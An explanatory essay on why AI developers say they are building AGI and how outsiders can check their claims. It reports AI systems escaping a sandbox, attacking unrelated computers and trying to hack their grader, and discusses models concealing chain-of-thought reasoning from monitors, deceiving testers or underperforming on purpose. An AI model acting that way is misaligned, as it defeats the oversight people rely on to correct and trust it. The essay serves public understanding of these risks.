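# How AI developers justify building AGI, and how outsiders can check their safety and benefit claims

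## What do AI developers claim, and what would count as checking it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies say they intend to build it. *AGI*, an overview of definitions by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, cites OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is working toward much the same thing under other names. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its first public sale of shares, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining "advanced AI" responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

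OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. They are also closed laboratories, meaning that they keep private their model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves), their training methods and most of their internal test results. Most of their audience therefore cannot examine the evidence behind their statements about why they are building AGI, how safe their systems are and what benefits AGI will bring.

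### What the companies mean by AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on technology and international security. He used it for systems that match or surpass the human brain and could replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation. Hardly anyone noticed the term at the time. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the dispute over the term, reports that a group of researchers independently chose the same name in 2002 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

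The best-known corporate definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on performance at paid work, not on consciousness or humanlike thought. The critical essay *Keep the Future Human* concludes that such a system could replace workers one for one, while lesser AI would only make them more productive. OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system might meet this looser definition but not the Charter's if it could beat most people on any test of reasoning but couldn't hold down a job.

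Google DeepMind's researchers proposed a scale in 2023 instead of a single threshold. It has five levels of performance, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and according to METR's summary, they rated the ChatGPT of the time as "Emerging AGI". Secondary accounts of Anthropic's definition differ. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, another Chinese commentary, 吴 (2026) writes that the company talks about "powerful AI" and ties the idea to risk, while Huxiu reports that the company's measure is the acceleration of research.

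Some of this disagreement comes from confusing how general a system is with how good it is. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that these are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Because those early models were general, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with them. Joscha Bach, who was in the field before the companies existed, denies that today's models qualify, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first.

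For some years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces its wording. An undisclosed 2023 agreement, which the press reported in 2024, defined AGI as systems able to earn the early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Then in April 2026 the two companies agreed on payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. The panel was the closest anyone had come to a formal check on a claim of AGI, and it seems to have lapsed before it had anything to verify. OpenAI also published new principles that April, and Heise's *OpenAI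 redefines its mission* (2026) reports that AGI is less prominent in them than in OpenAI's Charter.

OpenAI declared AGI, though not in a binding form, when it released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from the trade press in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

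The claim that an AI "outperforms humans" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the tasks and the required reliability, and Brockman specified neither. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, objects that he gave no definition, test or threshold, and adds that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results vary with both the task and the required reliability. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary office processes. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the required rate is 80%.

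### Why most of the evidence is out of reach

OpenAI said early on, in its Charter, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the limits on what outsiders can see. It argues that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and that what is hidden will matter more over time. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only in-house or give them only to chosen customers. They may also withhold details that would help criminals get around safeguards. As systems grow more complex, their final outputs reveal less about how they were produced. More capable models may also deceive their testers or do badly on purpose.

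The first of those reasons already applies to Astra. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, so subscribers can only test a weaker version. OpenAI also has an internal model more capable than Astra, which it credited with its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

The information developers publish often lacks detail. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, from early 2025, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complained that many developers published one accuracy figure per benchmark, with no breakdown of which questions the model got wrong. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Several of them work for organisations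 that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they have some stake in the access they ask for. Still, it is hard to deny their point that the companies with access have a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict can't see much.

### Three kinds of claim

A justification claim gives a reason why building AGI, or taking part in the race for it, is right. For example, OpenAI's Charter says that to be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society, the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since policy and safety advocacy "alone would be insufficient". A single organisation that trains no leading models yet does as much to change how AGI affects the world would disprove this. OpenAI offers some support for its claim in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it says that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. That would be false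 if its most useful safety results had come from small or old models, though checking this would first require ranking the results. Even if both statements are true, a company that builds leading models to gain influence could still add more danger than its influence removes.

A safety claim is a claim that a system, or the way a company develops it, poses no more than a stated level of risk. OpenAI made something close to one at Astra's launch, when it said that the model still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. That would be false if Astra could regularly finish such tasks while concealing the relevant reasoning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Unlike a safety claim, this warning gives no probability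 or level of risk, so hardly anything that happens could contradict it, even though it sounds franker than any reassurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, closely read the parts of the filing he considered relevant and thought the company was downplaying the danger quite a lot.

A benefit claim is a claim that a system does, or will do, people some stated good. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist say they aim to accelerate science, productivity and economic growth, ensure that the gains are widely shared, and "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The claim about growth would be false if science and the economy advanced no faster than they would have without AI, but nobody can observe that world without AI to make the comparison. The claim about sharing would be false if most of the gains stayed with a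 few owners. The promise of a personal AGI is harder to check because the meaning of "AGI" is unclear. If AGI is a spiritual concept, giving everyone a free chatbot account might fulfil the promise.

Evidence for one kind of claim is not evidence for another. For example, showing that a model explains medical bills well does not establish whether its successor will evade oversight, or whether the company should be building that successor.

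### Taking one safety claim apart

Each of these claims has four parts: the statement, the evidence, the argument that connects them, and the assumptions the argument needs. Companies usually publish the statement and leave readers to work out some of the rest. OpenAI's remark about Astra is short enough to examine part by part.

Models such as Astra write out their reasoning as text, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can have people or other models read it for signs of misbehaviour, but this works only as long as the text contains the reasoning that matters. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than the company would like in evaluations of whether the model could evade oversight. It called the decline in monitorability serious, though the remark about complex tasks softened that admission.

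The claim is that Astra appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. This is hedged with "appears" and doesn't include a rate. "Struggle" could describe a model that hides its reasoning one time in ten or one time in a thousand, and that difference matters greatly when a model is deployed to millions of people.

For the statement to reassure anyone, it needs an argument roughly like this:

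1. Seriously harmful actions are complex tasks.
2. Astra can't carry out complex tasks without writing out its reasoning.
3. It can't disguise that reasoning well.
4. So a monitor that reads the text will catch a seriously harmful plan.

OpenAI asserted something like the second and third steps. A listener has to fill in the first and last, and even then the conclusion doesn't include a level of risk.

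The evidence is the company's own evaluations, which also produced the unfavourable results about monitoring. The company deserves some credit for volunteering those results, but outsiders who hear the summary in a press briefing don't learn how many trials there were or what the tasks looked like.

The argument also rests on four assumptions. One is that the testers' elicitation brought out the model's full ability to hide things, and that the model wasn't holding back. Another is that the test tasks resemble the ones that would do damage in the world. A third is that the monitors OpenAI runs on the released product are as sensitive as those in the tests. The fourth, and probably the weakest, is the first step of the argument, since a model that reveals what it is doing on hard tasks might still do harm through a series of easy ones. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the original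 sentence is true. OpenAI doesn't seem to consider the matter settled either. Jakub Pachocki told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by reading the model's internal activity as well as its text.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, and companies benefit from this. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the three. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For frontier AI,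 they reserve "audit" for rigorous work by third parties with deep access to non-public information, and they grade these audits by how much confidence each can give.

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 shows the difference between the first two. This benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, measured Astra's score at 62.7% with its standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. This is a third-party evaluation. It also verifies the claim that Astra scored 99.9%, provided the claim mentions the adapter, but not the claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize itself warned that a near-perfect score does not prove a system is AGI.

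An audit of the claim about hidden reasoning would go much further. The auditor would want records of every trial, including those the company left out of its announcement, and would interview the staff who ran them. The auditor would also ask who decided that a serious decline in monitoring should not prevent release, and under what rule.

Some government processes look like checks on developers' claims but are not. Anthropic filed its S-1 with the US securities regulator, but the cover has a notice that no regulator has judged the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus. Brockman cited a US government review of Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that this review is voluntary and explicitly carries no power of advance approval, and that Europe has no check before release.

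### Who is able to check

The most useful thing to ask about a developer's claim is often who could find out that it was wrong.

Sometimes anyone can check a developer's claim. Willison reconstructed the history of the AGI clause from OpenAI's web pages, an archived copy and press reports. OpenAI says Astra can draft a tax return from a wage statement, and a subscriber with a wage statement can test this. A few trials can expose a false claim, but they won't establish how often the model gets it right.

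Outsiders can check other claims only with inside access. OpenAI says that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised processors at a site in Texas, and that Astra struggles to hide its reasoning. Outsiders can look for contradictions and missing numbers in what the company publishes, but they can't confirm either claim, even if it is true. Most important safety claims are of this kind, because they depend on tests of unreleased models, training records or decisions staff made in private.

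Some claims are about the future, so nobody, including the company, can check them yet. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its own researchers. Outsiders can already ask whether recent progress makes this plausible and whether any outcome would prove it wrong. "May" is compatible with every outcome, and "significant fraction" could mean a tenth or nine tenths. Even in March 2028, checking the forecast will require inside access, because it is about how OpenAI's staff and AI systems divide their work.

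## Why do developers say they are building AGI?

OpenAI's reasons for building AGI predate the company. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with some sort of nonprofit to ensure the technology belonged to the world. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which protests OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the email as evidence that the founders were trying to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development.

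The email contains a short version of the counterfactual argument that others will build AGI anyway, so the world is better off if a careful developer takes part. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept and considerably expanded this argument.

### OpenAI, 2018 to 2023

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI no longer mentioned Google and argued instead that it needed to be at the cutting edge. It would consider its mission fulfilled even if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

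A year later, two of the founders, Brockman and Sutskever, explained the urgency in *The OpenAI Mission*. They pointed out that AI had stalled several times in sixty years, but that since 2012 deep learning (training large neural networks on data) had made steady progress with a small set of simple tools. They thought this made AGI worth taking seriously, though they couldn't tell how far off it was. As an example of the benefits, they imagined a network of AI doctors with more clinical experience than any human could gain, available to everyone at very low cost.

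They compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company", which could create huge value or, like cigarette companies, do great damage. They worried that its operator might specify its goals badly, that malicious people might take control of it, or that the economy might grow out of control without improving human lives. They wanted to deal with these risks before anyone created AGI, because powerful systems are hard to change once people depend on them, as the long effort to add security to the internet shows. The post accompanied the announcement of a new legal structure, which OpenAI wanted especially so that it could raise more capital.

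Put together, the Charter and the post give this argument:

1. AGI may be within reach, and it would bring both enormous benefits and serious risks.
2. Powerful systems are hard to fix after release, so someone has to work on the risks before AGI exists.
3. Only an organisation at the cutting edge of AI can have enough influence over AGI's effects on society.
4. OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity, so it would use its influence for everyone's benefit.
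5. Therefore OpenAI should try to build AGI, unless a project with similar values gets close first.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that because AGI's upside was so great, it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop its development forever. OpenAI also argued for releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems. This would give people and institutions time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low, whereas a company that released nothing until it had built AGI might have only one chance to get it right.

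OpenAI also rejected a sharp division between safety and capabilities work, saying that the two often had to advance together. But it said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise, and that developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It expected to need new techniques for alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) as its models became more powerful. OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms from releasing models shifted.

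1. AGI's benefits are so great that society neither can nor should stop its development forever.
2. People adapt better to gradual change than to sudden change, and developers learn from systems in use.
3. Safety and capabilities often have to advance together.
4. Therefore OpenAI should build successively more powerful systems and release them as it goes.

### OpenAI in 2026

In its 2026 documents, OpenAI has put more weight on who will hold power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes one future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and another in which people hold that power in a decentralised way. OpenAI's stated goal is the second. Altman uses this goal to explain some of the company's business decisions that look strange, such as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. He argues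 that providing cheap AI for everyone requires a great deal of infrastructure.

"AGI" appears twelve times in the Charter and twice in these newer principles. The principles also omit the Charter's promise to stop competing with another project and start assisting it. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before it proceeds.

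In their June 2026 plan, Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity reaching rural American towns in the 1920s, where the deeper benefits came from what people chose to do with it. They also favour wide access for safety reasons, because they think concentrated power makes societies fragile and spreading it lets more of the world help build defences against disruption. They call automating everything unfulfilling and dangerous.

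The June plan also puts more emphasis on a reason OpenAI had mentioned in 2023 as a longer-term idea, that AI can help with alignment research. Altman and Pachocki describe alignment as a hard research problem, and think that OpenAI's researchers will need AI systems to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. On this view, building an automated AI researcher, one of the company's three main goals, is partly a safety project.

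Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that by September OpenAI was also calling for the race to slow down. Outlook Business reports that Pachocki asked for common safety standards so that people would not be "left behind by unchecked progress". Altman backed shared standards too. Kanchwala reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Altman warned against losing control of powerful systems and against concentrating them in a few hands, and said that pacing AI did not mean stopping innovation.

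Altman and Brockman gave the latest version of the rationale on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They start from the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control, and they treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They also give a commercial reason, that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and a national one, that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

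Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Its proposed limits are relative to human ability and could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's reason for wanting limits even on a perfectly aligned system: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

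OpenAI wants rivals to accept the same limits because being cautious alone puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Constantin reports that an AI agent got out of a training sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it). OpenAI says it then paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

The argument in OpenAI's 2026 documents is roughly this:

1. AI can give people more control over their own lives, and people should remain in control of the future.
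2. Concentrated power makes societies fragile, so as many people as possible should have advanced AI.
3. Researchers need capable AI systems to make fast progress on alignment.
4. A system far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control, however well its developers align it.
5. Therefore developers should keep building smarter AI and distribute it widely, but agree on limits to how far it exceeds people.

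### How OpenAI reworded its mission

American nonprofits have to describe their mission on an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether an organisation deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

OpenAI first described its mission as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans and capabilities openly. It dropped the sentence about sharing in 2018. In 2021 it changed the aim of helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself. The 2022 version added the word "safely" to the phrase about benefiting humanity. The 2024 version cut nearly everything, including the references to safety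 and freedom from financial pressure, and left only the sentence that OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

Before the latest tax return, only OpenAI's filings for 2022 and 2023 contained the word "safely", although all those before 2022 mentioned "safe" AI. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, mistakenly wrote that every earlier filing had contained "safely". The latest return kept one sentence of the mission and dropped the text around it. OpenAI had already used nearly the same sentence in its 2018 Charter.

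OpenAI published the shortened version in November 2025, while restructuring into a more conventional for-profit company. Gioino reports that the nonprofit foundation now has a 26% stake, and that investors had wanted to own shares without a cap on profits. In 2023, OpenAI had cited its cap on returns and its controlling nonprofit as safeguards against taking dangerous risks for money. The company explains the rewording by saying that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

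### Anthropic's reasons for taking part

Anthropic expresses more worry in the opening of *Core views on AI safety* (2023) than OpenAI does anywhere in its Charter. It says its founders thought AI could change the world as much as the scientific and industrial revolutions had, but weren't "confident it will go well". It admits that almost everyone who has made such claims about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so".

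Anthropic says in *Core views* that it builds its own models mainly because safety researchers need to study frontier systems. That work requires an institution that can afford large models and is willing to put safety first. In *The Checklist*, an essay on what succeeding at AI safety will involve, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman writes that the company's safety research therefore suffers along with its products if it can't get enough computing power, botches a major training run or misses an important new method.

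In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats that essay's definition of "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

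Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is mostly about danger. He compares the arrival of powerful AI to a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and thinks it is deeply unclear whether human institutions are mature enough to handle such power. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) calls the essay a must-read more for its remedies than for its warnings.

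If powerful AI is inevitable, it matters who has it first. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. It attributes the democracies' lead in computing power to American and allied innovation and to US controls on chip exports, and warns against making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In its statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic had already called for more urgency about the "need for democracies to keep the lead", as well as about AI's risks and economic effects. By June 2026 Amodei thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were tools of national strategic consequence.

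### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that one more company in the race can make it safer through a "race to the top", its name for using competition to spread safer practices among developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of this argument.

Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on people's choices and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. For example, whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero.

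A careful company can then improve other companies' choices by publishing safety techniques for them to copy and detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Its responsible practices can also attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to adopt similar practices.

Amodei writes that many of the people Anthropic hires say they came because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media, and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

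Amodei distinguishes the race to the top from a plan to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He acknowledges a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but by leading it also accelerates the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy also works to some extent for companies that aren't in the lead. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension, but thinks its record validates the strategy.

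His conclusion is about the whole industry's risk. If Anthropic operates in this way, he argues, the total risk from AI will be lower than it would have been without the company. The full argument across Anthropic's documents is:

1. Powerful AI would bring enormous benefits, and people would lose them if nobody built it.
2. Several actors can build it, so if careful developers held back, authoritarian states might have it first.
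3. The risks depend on how developers build AI, and the right choices can make them very small.
4. A careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models and push its competitors toward safer practices.
5. Therefore the overall risk is lower if Anthropic takes part, and Anthropic should build powerful AI.

For the third premise, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not specify what test or level of evidence would trigger this promise. The promise depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, unlike the one in OpenAI's Charter, which depended on another project's progress.

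### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

In January 2026, Amodei still wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". He recommended limited rules while people found out whether the evidence supported stronger ones. But in September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results if left unchecked.

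The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program that graded their performance, and some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not treat this as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

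People proposed pausing AI as early as 2023, but Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then. He has always asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Models in 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to solve later alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine" of information about how to build AI well and what goes wrong. He believes spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

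Amodei's plan for using that time starts with outside evaluators embedded in each company, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked progress can go, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks a coordinated slowdown would let developers do the safety work without losing their commercial advantage, and without America losing its lead.

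In November, in Part 2, Amodei again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three grounds: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. The result is an argument for a middle speed:

1. AI is advancing faster than developers can learn to understand and control it.
2. Researchers can learn enough from today's models to make good use of extra time.
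3. Stopping would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states get ahead.
4. Therefore companies and governments should slow AI's progress together without halting it.

Anthropic has taken some steps alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Critics want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, would stop altogether.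 Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, prefers a pause while governments negotiate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's "top" is high enough.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek

DeepMind's founders, who started the company in London in 2010, wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google DeepMind still argues mainly from benefits. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) says AGI could help with drug discovery, economic growth and climate change, and suggests that it could let a small organisation take on work that now needs a large, rich one. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, and James Manyika of Google added the political reason that democracies should lead in AI development. The argument is that (1) AGI could help solve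 major scientific and social problems, (2) countries are competing to lead in AI and democracies ought to win, and therefore (3) Google should build AGI, taking care over its risks.

Meta's rationale is that individuals should direct superintelligence themselves. In a July 2025 letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was in sight and would speed up human progress. He reasoned that developers could either direct it centrally toward automating work or give it to individuals to use for their own aims, and that people make better use of such power when they direct it themselves. He concluded that Meta should build a personal superintelligence for everyone. He contrasted this with others in the industry, who he thought wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts from what it produced.

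Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft also wanted to become more self-sufficient in AI research and hardware. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human-level performance at all tasks. He asks whether people can shape AI to help them flourish, and sees little point in asking whether it will surpass them, because he thinks it already has in some ways.

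In a text published by interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, Suleyman rejects "an unbounded entity with total autonomy" and proposes a more limited superintelligence for particular domains, which must remain subordinate to humanity forever. He argues that (1) AI will surpass people in many ways, (2) whether this is good for them depends on what developers build, and (3) specialised systems can bring practical benefits to billions of people while staying under control. He concludes that (4) Microsoft should build this specialised kind of superintelligence.

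Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe. He had signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in AI development, and at xAI's launch he said he would still pause advanced AI if he could. But he thought a pause was unrealistic. He also argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. He concluded that he should build an AI that seeks the truth as far as possible. His argument makes curiosity both the system's purpose and its main protection against disaster, which no other developer discussed here proposes.

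DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his reasons in two interviews with the Chinese business publication Waves, in 2023 and 2024. He described AGI as a fundamental scientific question worth pursuing out of curiosity about human intelligence, even without an obvious commercial payoff. He also argued that China had long built on other countries' inventions and had to start contributing original work in AI, and that AI should be cheap enough for everyone to use. He used these arguments to justify doing basic research toward AGI and releasing DeepSeek's models openly.

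### Which developers give which reasons

Five reasons recur in these documents. In the table, a dash means that the reason is absent from the developer's statements described above.

| Developer | Benefits | Inevitability | National rivalry | Safety research needs frontier models | Wide distribution of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, in 2015 and 2023 | In part: countries' stake in the most capable systems | Yes, including AI that helps with alignment research | Yes, and most strongly in 2026 |
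| Anthropic | Yes | Yes: stopping is "infeasible" | Yes: democracies must lead | Yes | — |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | — | Yes: democracies should lead | — | In part: help for small organisations |
| Meta | Yes | In part: superintelligence is in sight | — | — | Yes: a personal superintelligence for everyone |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes: AI will surpass people in many ways | — | — | — |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | Yes: a pause is unrealistic | — | — | — |
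| DeepSeek | Understanding intelligence | — | In part: China should stop following | — | Yes: cheap, openly released models |

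## Do those reasons justify building it?

Most of the developers' reasons for building AGI depend on the claim that others will build it anyway. A careful company can set an example only if others are building AGI too, and a democracy needs to build it first only if someone else is trying to. If no one else were trying, the benefits would be the only reason left.

### Would others build it anyway?

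Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI inevitable. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He thinks new technologies develop toward whatever makes money, and that regulation can change what is profitable by rewarding some uses and punishing others.

A contributor to the forum thread *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* doubted that new companies would replace these if they closed, because the founders were believers who took up AGI when most of the field treated it as taboo and there was little profit in it. That is a fair point about 2015, and it suggests that OpenAI's founders may have helped create the race they feared, but it is much weaker now. Karpf writes that Anthropic is boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, and with that much money available, someone would surely take over a departing company's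 customers and staff.

Calling AGI "inevitable" also confuses whether it will arrive with when. Amodei's call to slow down makes sense only if companies and governments can affect the timing. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) quotes Altman as telling the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "We have a choice in front of us". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also briefed the Council, thinks the companies' chief executives don't act as if they believe they have a choice.

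Believing that a race to build AGI is inevitable can help make it so. Amodei criticizes the belief that doom is inevitable as a "false and self-fulfilling belief", and belief in an inevitable race can be self-fulfilling too. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, describing colleagues who "accepted that the whole race is happening" and tried only to make their own work as safe as they could. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that some of those who stayed publicly endorsed Coxon's warning.

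The developers' best answer is that stopping everyone is very hard. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Bengio tells this story as a warning, but it also supports the developers' answer. A commenter on *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 forum post, thought an extended pause would require the intelligence services and armed forces of most leading nations to keep computing power, talent and know-how away from everyone. Chips and published methods would keep improving in the meantime, so progress might jump when the pause ended.

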